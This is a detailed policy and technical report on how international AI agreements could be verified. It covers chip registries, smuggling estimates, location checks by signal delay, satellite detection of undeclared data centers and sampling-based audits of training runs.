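Many standards need every host country to allow inspection, because a developer that wants to avoid it can move to one that refuses. If the world had 20 million H100e, one of the twenty hosts would have about a million, enough for a hundred clusters of the size in the Malaysian example. Even if each host were independently 95% likely to consent, the chance that all twenty would is only 36%. With two hosts, it would be 90%. This is the best argument for concentration, but it only partly applies today, because countries other than the United States and China have 18% of AI compute, or 3.6 million H100e out of 20 million, and several of them could host a large training run.

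Governments' decisions also depend on each other. The United States is unlikely to open its data centers to verification while China keeps its own closed, and China has the same reason to wait, particularly as each fears exposing secrets to the other. If each consents only if the other does, a Chinese refusal could close 82% of the world's AI compute to verification, although China hosts only 10%.

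### Where the United States and China stand

The United States opposes international regulation of AI, which the Trump administration calls "superintelligence" or SI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day he told reporters that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ, neither their content nor a date for negotiating them has been announced. An arrangement between two governments would not contradict Trump's opposition to global rules, but it could easily leave an international standard-setting body with no role.

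Schwab and colleagues describe two pessimistic views of whether this could change. The analyst Anton Leicht argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. A study from Chatham House, a British think tank, concludes that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. If either is right, a verifier has no access to most of the world's AI compute for now.

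China calls for more international coordination. At the APEC summit, Xi urged members to keep trade and technology open, and he and other Asian leaders said that AI should be shared fairly and regulated, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals deal with sharing the technology and agreeing on rules, and as reported, none would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers. China also gives up little by supporting international rules while the United States rejects them, so its statements are weak evidence that it would accept inspections.

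The two governments have begun to talk directly, but nothing they have announced includes verification. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the official Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce places the dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump made clear that he intended to share little, explaining that the United States was ahead by at least a year. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

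The incident channel could help in an emergency, but each government decides what to report. If one government sends no alert, the other can't tell whether nothing has happened or the first has chosen not to report an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

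Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report republished by ChinaTechNews. This topic is more promising because shared methods would make results easier to compare, and a later agreement on verification would probably need them. For now, each country would test its own models and decide which results to share. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would be on 27 November.

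When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Like other rules on how AI is used, this one would be hard to verify by inspecting data centers.

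## Counting chips from the factory to the data center

An inspector allowed into a country's data centers still needs to know which chips should be there. A chip registry would provide that list by recording each AI chip's owner and location, and updating the record when the chip is sold or moved. Nobody has yet built a registry for the world's AI chips. Companies already keep many of the records it would need, but separately, and each record covers only part of a chip's life.

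### From the factory to the scrapyard

| Step | Who holds the record | How a verifier could check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The foundry, usually TSMC | Compare wafers processed with working dies and scrap | The foundry reports working dies as scrap |
| Packaging | The packaging company, usually TSMC | Compare finished chips with the memory delivered | A packaging company outside the scheme finishes the chips |
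| Identification | The chip designer, such as Nvidia | Test a secret key stored in the chip | Someone copies a printed serial number |
| Sale | The designer and the server assembler | Match the two companies' invoices | The buyer is a front company |
| Resale | The seller and the buyer | Require both to confirm the transfer | Neither reports it |
| Installation | The data center operator | Visit the site and test the chips | The operator shows replicas |
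| Relocation | The owner, the shipper and customs | Match export and import declarations | The shipper describes the goods falsely |
| Retirement | The owner or a recycler | Watch the chips being destroyed | The owner reports working chips as scrap |

The first two steps are the easiest to check, because few companies are involved and their records should agree. Suppose each chip of a certain model carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant that received 8 million stacks should have produced about a million chips, minus any lost to breakage. If it reports only 950,000, the verifier can ask what happened to the other 400,000 stacks.

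Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They consider this technically sufficient for new chips because only a handful of factories would need watching. Their analysis does not cover legal or commercial obstacles, or how two rival countries would check each other's enforcement.

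A serial number is enough to catch honest mistakes, but a determined smuggler can copy it. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), American prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring used replica servers to deceive inspectors. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is harder to fake. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only its own key could have produced, so a replica with the right label would fail.

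Chips already sold are much harder to register. The designer knows the first buyer, but to trace the chips after that, the verifier depends on declarations from a large number of owners, and those with something to hide are the least likely to make them. Rapid growth would gradually shrink this problem. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a registry of every new chip would cover 60% of all compute after one year and 84% after two. However, there would still be enough older chips for many large clusters.

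### What the public figures leave unaccounted for

The basic sum for any inventory is:

unaccounted for = produced − retired − located

Koopmanschap and Barten provide figures for a rough version of this sum, taken from Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, they count 15.7 million that Epoch traced to a named company and 1.12 million that it attributed to China. Another 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. If a chip with a known owner counts as located and no chips have been retired, the sum is:

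20.2 − 0 − (15.7 + 1.12) ≈ 3.4 million

The small difference from 3.36 million comes from rounding. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. The total matches the roughly 20 million H100e implied by Epoch AI's ownership figures. In addition, 1.12 million is just over 5% of that total, the same as the Chinese share given earlier. The unit matters to an inspector with a list of serial numbers, because 100,000 H100e could be about 38,000 of Nvidia's GB200s or more than 300,000 of its older A100s.

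Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch has identified house about 3 million H100e, only 15% of the 20.2 million, which leaves the location of about 17 million unknown. Most of these are probably in ordinary data centers owned by well-known companies, since Epoch looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare the chips Epoch has not located.

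Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the remaining stock, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if known owners still have their chips and would declare them all. A government that wanted a secret cluster could take chips from a company whose purchases are public.

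Small percentage errors also conceal large clusters. An error of 0.5% in a stock of 20 million is:

20,000,000 × 0.005 = 100,000 H100e

An error of 0.5% of the current stock would be 100,000 H100e, ten times the size of the cluster that could pass the EU's training threshold in 23 days. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a range fourteen times as wide as that error. Public sales estimates therefore can't rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000. A registry of individual chips could be far more accurate, but its percentage error would have to keep falling as the stock grows. After another year of 2.5-fold growth, 0.5% of the stock would be 250,000 H100e.

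Some chips would seem to be missing even if nobody cheated, because Epoch AI's totals include delivered chips that are still with a server assembler or waiting for installation. At the current growth rate, the latest month's deliveries make up about 1.5 million of every 20 million H100e. The registry would need to record who holds each of these chips until it is installed, because otherwise a smuggled chip would look the same as a late delivery.

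### Chips that disappeared after sale

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling provides the best evidence of how chips go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, enough to fill more than six clusters of 100,000 H100e each.

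Epoch estimated the total in two ways. One, the diversion estimate, starts with chips that allegedly left the legitimate supply chain. Indictments and news investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of these chips, almost 90% of them in two cases. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

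The resale estimate starts from journalists' interviews with sellers of smuggled chips in China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It then added chips that bypass these sellers, which gave a median estimate of about 700,000.

The two medians are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The upper end of each estimate's confidence interval is about nine or ten times the lower end, so the intervals were very likely to overlap. The estimates also share some cases, so they are not fully independent. Epoch averaged the two sets of simulated results, which narrowed the combined interval, but the added precision is justified only to the extent that the estimates are independent.

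Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total differs eightfold between the ends of that range. A registry would help because officials could count the missing chips instead of guessing how much smuggling had gone undetected.

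In September 2026, Epoch AI added evidence from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling could produce such a gap if exporters disguise the goods and importers declare them, since selling restricted chips is legal in China. But countries can also record goods in transit differently, and not every server contains AI chips. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the whole gap would equal about 180,000 H100e.

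Searching trade records for individual shipments finds much less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap Epoch found. C4ADS counted only chips mentioned explicitly in the documents, and smugglers have good reason not to mention them.

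Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to count even one owner's chips. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI converts the gap of 50,000 into about 111,000 H100e, slightly more than the 0.5% error above. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its processors there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The Information alleged that a wider network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 chips to China, but Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

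In another case, records helped trace a machine after it had gone missing. In November 2026, Bloomberg found serial numbers in Chinese documents for a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, installed at a data center in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, matched the numbers to its shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that Gigabyte had the required export permits and the customer's signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

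Concentrated production did not prevent these losses. Nvidia designed most of the smuggled chips, and a few factories made them, but the chips then passed through assemblers, resellers and cloud companies that did not have to report to a common registry. The smuggling shows that a registry would have to follow chips well beyond the first buyer, and that some owners would go to great lengths to deceive it. Nobody has tried such a registry, so the smuggling doesn't show that one would fail.

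### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can check where a chip is without visiting it by measuring how quickly it answers a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has had to travel there and back in that time, so the chip's distance d from the server that sent the message must satisfy:

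d ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. If the signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres, because signals in fibre-optic cables travel about a third slower than light in empty space and cables rarely run in a straight line.

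A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can delay the reply of a nearby chip. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by adding a delay, but can't make it seem closer unless another device near the server answers in its place. The secret key is meant to prevent that substitution. If someone extracted the key, a small computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shanghai.

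The method is least useful near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply from a chip in less than a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, but only if the chip replies to them fast enough.

Even knowing a chip's exact location would not show who is using it or what for. A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Johor without moving it. A chip that is switched off in a warehouse sends no reply, and neither does a broken one, so someone would have to visit the site to find out why.

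Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates where chips are partly from network delays. It runs on the customer's servers and reports to Nvidia's cloud service. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it unlikely to stop smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

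According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 data center processors, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. If all 100,000 were GB200s, they would amount to about 260,000 H100e, or little more than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The new requirement will raise that share, but as announced, it applies only to neoclouds. A front company that never intends to run the chips would have no reason to install the software voluntarily.

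Newer chips are easier to verify. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the Fleet Intelligence software works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But it can cryptographically confirm that the hardware is genuine only on the two later generations. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will check locations during government audits.

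### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would legally require some of these checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill was not yet law in early December, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

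The bill directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that can reveal whether advanced chips sent abroad have gone to a prohibited country. The options include signal-based location checks, company attestations and inspections. The committee's version does not require location technology or remote shutdown, and companies could count some of their existing security practices toward compliance. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on which mechanisms the department accepts. An attestation from the buyer would add little to the written promise that Gigabyte already had.

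The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes the association's objection harder to defend.

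Inspections under the bill might also be too predictable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can bring back or borrow chips for the count. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this practical point is sound.

The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it apparently wouldn't cover a chip already abroad until the chip is re-exported or transferred. It also wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, which has about 72% of the world's AI compute. The bill could help stop smuggling, but an international verifier would need another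 source for most of its chip inventory.

### Malaysia's plan to record chip imports

Malaysia began controlling exports of AI chips before it tried to record imports. Since July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has needed a permit, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025). Customs officers have caught some violations. In October 2026, they seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport that a shipper had falsely declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

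Without import records, however, officials can't tell when a chip that should still be in Malaysia has left. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked the United States for the names of Nvidia's Malaysian customers so that his officials could use them to create the records.

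The rules on disclosing processor imports and electricity use that Johari announced in November are not yet law. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data center bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The disclosures would cover only processors under American export controls, excluding Huawei's.

Electricity figures could reveal a site that uses far less power than its declared chips should need. But The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an objection from Tom's Hardware that electricity use alone is not a reliable way to count chips. Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. If operators report only a total, an operator that replaced 1,000 Blackwell chips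 with 1,000 old A100s would still report the correct number.

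## Finding undeclared data centers

Inspectors who visit every data center on a country's list can check whether the operators counted their chips correctly, but not whether the list leaves out a data center. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it omits nothing it should contain.

Iraq is the best-known case of an incomplete declaration. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material it declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. But the IAEA's agreement with Iraq gave inspectors little means of looking for anything undeclared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council obliged it to let them look. That year they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

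The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities, let inspectors into more places at short notice and allow them to take environmental samples, which can contain particles of enriched uranium years after the uranium is gone. A verifier of AI agreements would need similar access rights but would have no equivalent of the samples, because chips leave no residue that would identify them once they are removed from a building.

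### Images from satellites and aircraft

A verifier can use satellite images without the host state's consent. The IAEA routinely uses them to check states' reports and plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A large AI data center can look like a warehouse from above, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish it: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation.

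The cooling equipment also indicates how much electricity the computers use, since nearly all of it turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit document converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

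The method can produce large errors if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

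Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete, but images showed that they were still nearing completion in August. An analyst who did not know about the site would have had to pick it out from all the other construction sites in the Gulf.

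Infrared images may help because they show heat. Wasil and colleagues consider heat difficult to mask, although they acknowledge that an owner might conceal the cooling. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and view a building from the side, but the host state can close its airspace to them. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in spring 2025, when the company had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

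### Electricity, documents and staff

A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. A verifier could look for this pattern in an electricity company's records, but would need the company's cooperation or a spy. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records at all. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining power records with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may draw far more electricity than its neighbours.

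Permits can be more precise than either. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and power of its generators. Epoch AI had six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. This research depends on local governments publishing their documents, and a government that wanted to keep a site secret would not publish any.

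Buying the equipment also leaves records with suppliers, customs offices and banks. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for chip imports far above what a region's declared data centers need, and having banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. The exporting country can provide much of this information without the host state's help. But front companies can obscure it, as the smuggling cases show, and chips made in the country that uses them never pass through customs.

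Employees, contractors and neighbours may know about a site that no image or document reveals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers received $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A reward does little if a government can stop its staff from contacting a verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would require the host state's consent. Small sites also have fewer staff who might report them.

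Spying on network traffic is not a very promising way to find undeclared data centers, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data center. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm that a suspected site is a data center, but they can't be used to search a whole country.

### The 10-megawatt limit

All of these signals weaken as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a method of enforcing an agreement stops working. For satellite search, they put it at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e. They think satellite search is reliable above that size if nobody is hiding the site, but might fail below it.

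The figure comes from a single test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Because the test included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than this publicly available program can.

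Cooling is a physical reason to expect a limit of about this size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital.

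The table summarises how Koopmanschap and Barten assess sites of different sizes. The power figure for 100,000 H100e scales up their figure for 10,000.

| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling | What it could be mistaken for | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Any of millions of mid-size businesses | Very low |
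| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Low |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other large data centers, cryptocurrency mines, factories | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Larger versions of the same equipment | Very large industrial sites | High; difficult to hide, but not impossible |

A program that recognises every data center above 10 MW could still mistake other buildings for data centers, and Clymer's 100% doesn't measure how often that happens. If a program searched a country with a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms while searching for perhaps a single undeclared site. Analysts could dismiss many of them by looking at more images, but someone would have to visit the rest. Inspectors would need access rights for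 those visits, like those that followed the Iraqi case.

The satellite detection limit is also too high for some rules that a verifier might have to check. At 50% utilisation, a cluster of 5,000 H100s, half the size that satellites can reliably find, would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 47 days. A cluster of 1,000 would do so in less than eight months. One of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold more than 600 times lower than the satellite limit.

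Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other two tasks in verifying an agreement, tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites. Those two tasks involve chips the verifier already knows about. If the threshold falls because developers need less compute for the same capability, inspectors can still monitor each known chip and follow new ones from the factory. As a last resort, a government can cut the power to a declared site. A lower threshold makes hidden sites harder to find, because smaller sites give off weaker signals and resemble more ordinary buildings.

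The argument is convincing on technical difficulty, but politics could reverse the order. A government might let a foreign satellite photograph a data center long before it let foreign inspectors work inside. In that case monitoring would fail first, even though it is technically easier.

Successful chip tracking would make the search much easier. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the verifier would only have to look for chips that already existed when the agreement began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends relying mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain rather than on detecting secret data centers.

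### What Epoch AI learned about Horinger

Epoch AI runs the largest public search for AI data centers, which it presented in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* in November 2025. An early version located sites with about 15% of the world's known AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the search covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

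That is rapid progress, but the percentage does not measure how well outsiders can find secret sites. Epoch AI usually starts with a company announcement, a news report or an existing database, and turns to satellite images once it knows roughly where to look. This method could miss a site whose owner never told anyone about it.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a site once they know where it is. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, last updated in November 2026, it holds about 81,000 H100e and draws 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI dated the start of each building mostly from satellite images:

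- In June 2025, Building 1 was complete, and coloured smears over some of its cooling fans showed that they were turning. Satellites often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving object leaves coloured traces. This building provided 19,000 H100e.
- In March 2026, water vapour rose from Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as fully operational.
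- By May, the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars stood outside. The estimate rose to 41,000 H100e.
- In August, the fans on Building 5 were turning, which brought the total to 81,000.

Building 2 looked nearly finished by then. According to a September notice from the local government, it had completed an acceptance procedure, so Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and expected the building to open in late December. Epoch AI also left out one of the campus's three zones because it lacked the cooling that AI chips need.

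The estimate of computing power is less certain than the construction dates, because it depends on which chips are inside. Epoch AI inferred from company statements and the chips available at the time that the site uses two models of Huawei's Ascend. Electrical power alone would not have been enough to estimate computing power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes another Chinese site with almost the same IT power, 169 MW, but only 32,000 H100e. The difference arises because Zhangbei probably uses Nvidia's H20. Another Epoch AI list puts Zhangbei at 66,000 H100e. Since estimates for a well-known site can differ by a factor of two, a verifier could not use them to check a chip count.

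Huawei had also never hidden Horinger. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government published notices about its progress. The study is good evidence that outsiders can check whether a declared site is roughly as large as its owner says, but much weaker evidence that they would have found Horinger if China had wanted to keep it secret.

### Few countries or few buildings

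AI compute can be concentrated in a few countries, in a few large buildings, or both. Only concentration in buildings makes an undeclared site easier to find. Suppose two countries each have a million H100e, one in ten sites of 100,000 and the other in 10,000 sites of 100. Satellites would probably find every site in the first country and none in the second.

Much of the world's compute is currently in large buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 sites held about 44% of it in September 2026, an average of roughly half a percent each. A later count by Epoch AI covers 99 sites with a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Their average capacity is about 206 megawatts, about twenty times the satellite limit.

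Because AI compute is concentrated in a few countries, there are fewer governments to persuade, but this hardly narrows the search for undeclared data centers, which could be in any country with enough electricity. Epoch AI places 72% of AI compute in the United States, but knowing this does not help anyone find a secret site in Central Asia or in Texas.

A small national share can also include a site large enough to matter. Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, and about 0.4% of the roughly 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025. A country whose only AI compute was a site of this size would barely appear in a ranking of countries by compute. Yet a training run using all of Horinger's chips at 50% utilisation would pass the EU's threshold in about three days. China has at least one larger site, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*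 puts at 123,000 H100e.

Compute might not stay in large buildings under an agreement. Developers build them because training a model in one place is efficient, and today they have little reason to hide. If an agreement banned large training runs, Scher and Thiergart expect that violators would train covertly, perhaps by spreading a run across several sites with around 5,000 chips each. Training across distant sites is harder, but each site would be below the size limit for satellite detection, so they conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

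## Checking what declared data centers are doing

A verifier with a complete list of data centers and their chips would still need to find out what the chips were used for. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), besides searching for hidden sites, a verifier has to confirm that the declared jobs ran as described, that the models and data met the rules, and that the known machines did nothing else.

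*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposed a method that later designs have built on. The operator records and keeps evidence of its work, and the verifier later checks a random sample of that evidence.

### One training run from declaration to answer

Suppose a developer plans the training run from the earlier example, in which 10,000 H100s perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. An agreement permits the run if the developer reports its total compute and excludes cyberattack code from the training data.

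Before a training run starts, the developer declares which chips it will use and sends the verifier a hash of its training program, settings and data. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. The developer can therefore keep its files secret for now, but can't alter them later without the verifier noticing.

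During the run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters (a checkpoint) and sends the verifier a hash of it. Shavit calls the settings, data and checkpoints a training transcript. To link the transcript to chips, Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware pause the chip at random moments and store a hash of the parameters in its memory. Inspectors would later read the stored hashes on a random sample of chips. A secret training run would leave hashes that match no declared transcript.

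If the developer saves a checkpoint every six minutes, the 90 days contain 21,600 segments. Once the verifier has all the hashes, it picks 300 segments at random. The developer must then produce the checkpoints at both ends of each chosen segment and the data in between. If a file is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer fails the check.

A computer cluster that both sides trust then repeats the 300 segments. It starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares its result, W′, with the later checkpoint, W. Tiny hardware-level differences make an exact match unlikely, so the verifier accepts any difference below a small tolerance ε:

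‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The 300 segments represent 30 hours of the original run, or 1.4% of it. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 300 hours to repeat them if it worked as efficiently as the original. Shorter segments would reduce this work but increase the number of checkpoints. Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes. Even at one terabyte each, 21,600 of them would fill 21.6 petabytes.

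The trusted cluster has no connection to the outside world, because it handles the developer's model and data. Once the segments have passed, the verifier's programs search the transcript for forbidden data and add up the compute, and only the result leaves the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a more recent working draft, describes a cluster of at least three separately built computers, including one that the developer's side trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All the computers receive the same inputs, and an answer leaves the cluster only if they agree on it. If nothing is wrong, the answer can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

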